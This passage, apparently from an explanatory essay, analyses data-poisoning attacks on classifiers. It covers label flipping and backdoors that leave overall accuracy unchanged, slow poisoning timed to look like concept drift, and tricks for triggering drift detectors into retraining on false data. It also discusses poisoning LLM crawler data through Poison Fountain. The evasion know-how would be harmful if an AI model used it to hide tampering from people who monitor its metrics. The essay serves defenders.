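Khan and Abusaqer conclude that indiscriminate poisoning shows up in standard metrics while backdoors stay comparatively hidden. This is mostly right for the two linear models. But the random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, lost less than 1 point of accuracy even with a fifth of its labels wrong. Chance alone can cause a change that small on 2,000 test images. The attack barely worked on the forest, so there was little damage to notice, and the result doesn't really contradict NIST's claim.

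The size of a fall in accuracy also doesn't show what caused it. On the clothing images, the backdoor lowered the linear SVM's accuracy by 3.30 points, slightly more than logistic regression lost with 10% of its labels wrong. Those labels were flipped at random, the crudest kind of indiscriminate attack, in a single run with one random seed.

Overall accuracy is much less informative when one class is rare. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small neural network to recognise six kinds of vehicle from about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Relabelling 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the data) as "car" made the network classify 95.7% of test trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6% before and after the relabelling.

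The attack is error-specific, and it is targeted because it concerns one class. Dahme shows that such an attack can lower any model's accuracy by at most the class's share of the data. The bound assumes that the test data have the same mix of classes and that accuracy on the other classes doesn't fall.

For the same reason, a far worse failure could barely change overall accuracy. A classifier that called every vehicle a car would have 84.4% accuracy, only 3.2 points below the working model, although it would misclassify every vehicle in the other five classes. Averaging accuracy equally across the six classes would expose the failure, because the score would be only 16.7%. An attacker who wants the most errors, however, has to make the classifier miss cars, which would quickly show up in overall accuracy. Even when classes are equally common, an average can hide large differences between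 them. In the two-class example, moving the boundary by 1.5 produces 25.1% error overall, but 50% in one class and almost none in the other.

The truck result warrants caution. The training set contained only about 182 trucks, so the attacker changed the labels of roughly a quarter of them, and fewer than 80 remained for testing. The unchanged accuracy is also puzzling. If the clean network had recognised every truck, the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Either the clean network already mistook many trucks for something other than cars, or the attacked network did better on other classes, or differences between training runs hid the loss. Dahme reports that the clean network almost never classified a truck as a car, but not how often it classified trucks correctly.

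Dahme also tried a backdoor, adding a bright patch to the picture of each altered recording's sound frequencies. The network misclassified 94.87% of test trucks as cars whether or not they had the patch, so the attack amounted to label flipping. Dahme says that checking scores for individual classes catches flipped labels but not backdoors. In this experiment, the check would have caught both, because the network also misclassified trucks without the patch. Dahme prefers to sign the data files cryptographically, so that any later change is detectable. This would not help if the attacker was the person who first labelled the recordings.

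Even scores for each class reveal very little about attacks on a single input. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that defenders find the most vulnerable inputs in advance and give them extra protection. For some target classes, attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time on images that the network often got wrong during clean training, but 47.28% on images that it classified confidently.

All these tests also assume clean test data. A developer who downloads unlearnable examples and sets some aside for testing may see high accuracy, because the test images contain the same added patterns as the training images.

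### Who gains from general failure

Evasion clearly benefits fraudsters and spammers, who need the system to accept their own inputs. NIST cites more than 80,000 attempts to fool the ID.me face-recognition service in the second half of 2020, when several US states were using it to check claims for unemployment benefits. People used masks, deepfakes and pictures of someone else. Analysts also found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating the smallest change that would cross the boundary.

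An attacker may want a classifier to fail for everybody so that its owner stops using it. NIST describes early poisoning attacks, on spam filters and on a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, that were meant to degrade the whole system enough to prevent its use. If a spam filter blocks so much legitimate mail that its owner turns it off, all the spam gets through. An attacker with this aim doesn't need to avoid detection for long, and may even want the owner to notice. Microsoft shut down Tay, a Twitter chatbot, after 16 hours because it had begun to post racist and offensive comments, which Biggio and Roli attribute to poisoning.

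Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest a different motive for competitors, who could gain an advantage by making a rival's service slightly less accurate for most of its customers. There is little evidence that companies do this. Biggio and Roli mention an accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab poisoned competing products by submitting false examples to VirusTotal, a shared malware-checking service. Kaspersky denied any wrongdoing.

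Cost may also discourage such attacks. An attacker would need 100,000 phones to send made-up updates from 0.01% of a billion. At the $25 per device that Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate, the phones would cost $2.5 million, before paying engineers to break into them and keep the malicious code working. An attacker who took over other people's phones instead would probably profit more from stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud than from making a keyboard's predictions worse. Poisoning a public dataset can be much cheaper, so cost is less of a deterrent there.

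Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a project whose stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". This aim is indiscriminate, since the project wants models to get worse for everyone. It gives website owners links to faulty code, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' web crawlers to collect. Futurism noted that it was unclear how many sites would take part or how easily companies could filter out the material. Artists who use unlearnable examples, by contrast, want to protect only their own work.

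### Slow damage that looks like drift

A classifier's accuracy often falls without an attack because the world changes after training. For example, customers' tastes shift or a sensor begins to fail. This is called concept drift, and slow damage from an attack can look like it. Shejwalkar and colleagues warn that in federated learning, a provider without a reliable benchmark may not notice even a lasting loss of accuracy.

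Suppose an attacker moves the boundary in the two-class example by 0.1 every month. After five months the error has risen from 6.7% to 9.1%, but never by more than 0.9 points in a month. Chance could easily produce a change that size between two monthly tests on 1,000 inputs each. Comparing the latest result with the first would make the rise easier to see, but genuine drift could cause the same rise.

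An attacker can also exploit systems that adapt to drift. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, explain that drift detectors commonly work in two stages. A warning makes the system start saving recent examples, and a full alarm makes it replace the old classifier with one trained on them. An attacker who sends enough false data to set off the alarm can therefore make the system retrain on that data. If 300 poisoned examples arrive while the system is saving 1,000, they make up 30% of the new training set, though they would be only 3% of a history of 10,000. False data can also delay the system's response to a real change.

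Korycki and Krawczyk say that existing detectors can't tell real drift from drift that an attacker has simulated. They built one that learns the normal structure of the data and limits the influence of corrupted examples, and report that it was highly robust in their tests. *Online AutoML* gives more recent evidence of the difficulty, from experiments with a common detector that tracks how far apart a classifier's errors are. The detector's alarms had no clear overlap with label-flip attacks, and only a few coincided with other kinds of poisoning, so neither an alarm nor its absence was good evidence of whether an attack was happening.

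Biggio and Roli recommend frequent retraining to keep up with new evasion attacks, but each round gives a poisoner another chance. NIST gives the example of systems that detect attacks on industrial equipment. Operators retrain these systems on recent sensor readings because the equipment's behaviour changes over time. An attacker can therefore imitate the readings of corrupted sensors during training and make a later attack look normal.

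A developer with some recent data from a trusted source can distinguish between the two explanations by training a second classifier on part of that data and testing both classifiers on the rest. Drift alone should not make a regularly retrained classifier much less accurate than one trained on a smaller trusted sample. If it is much less accurate, its training data are worth inspecting, although ordinary labelling mistakes could cause the same result.
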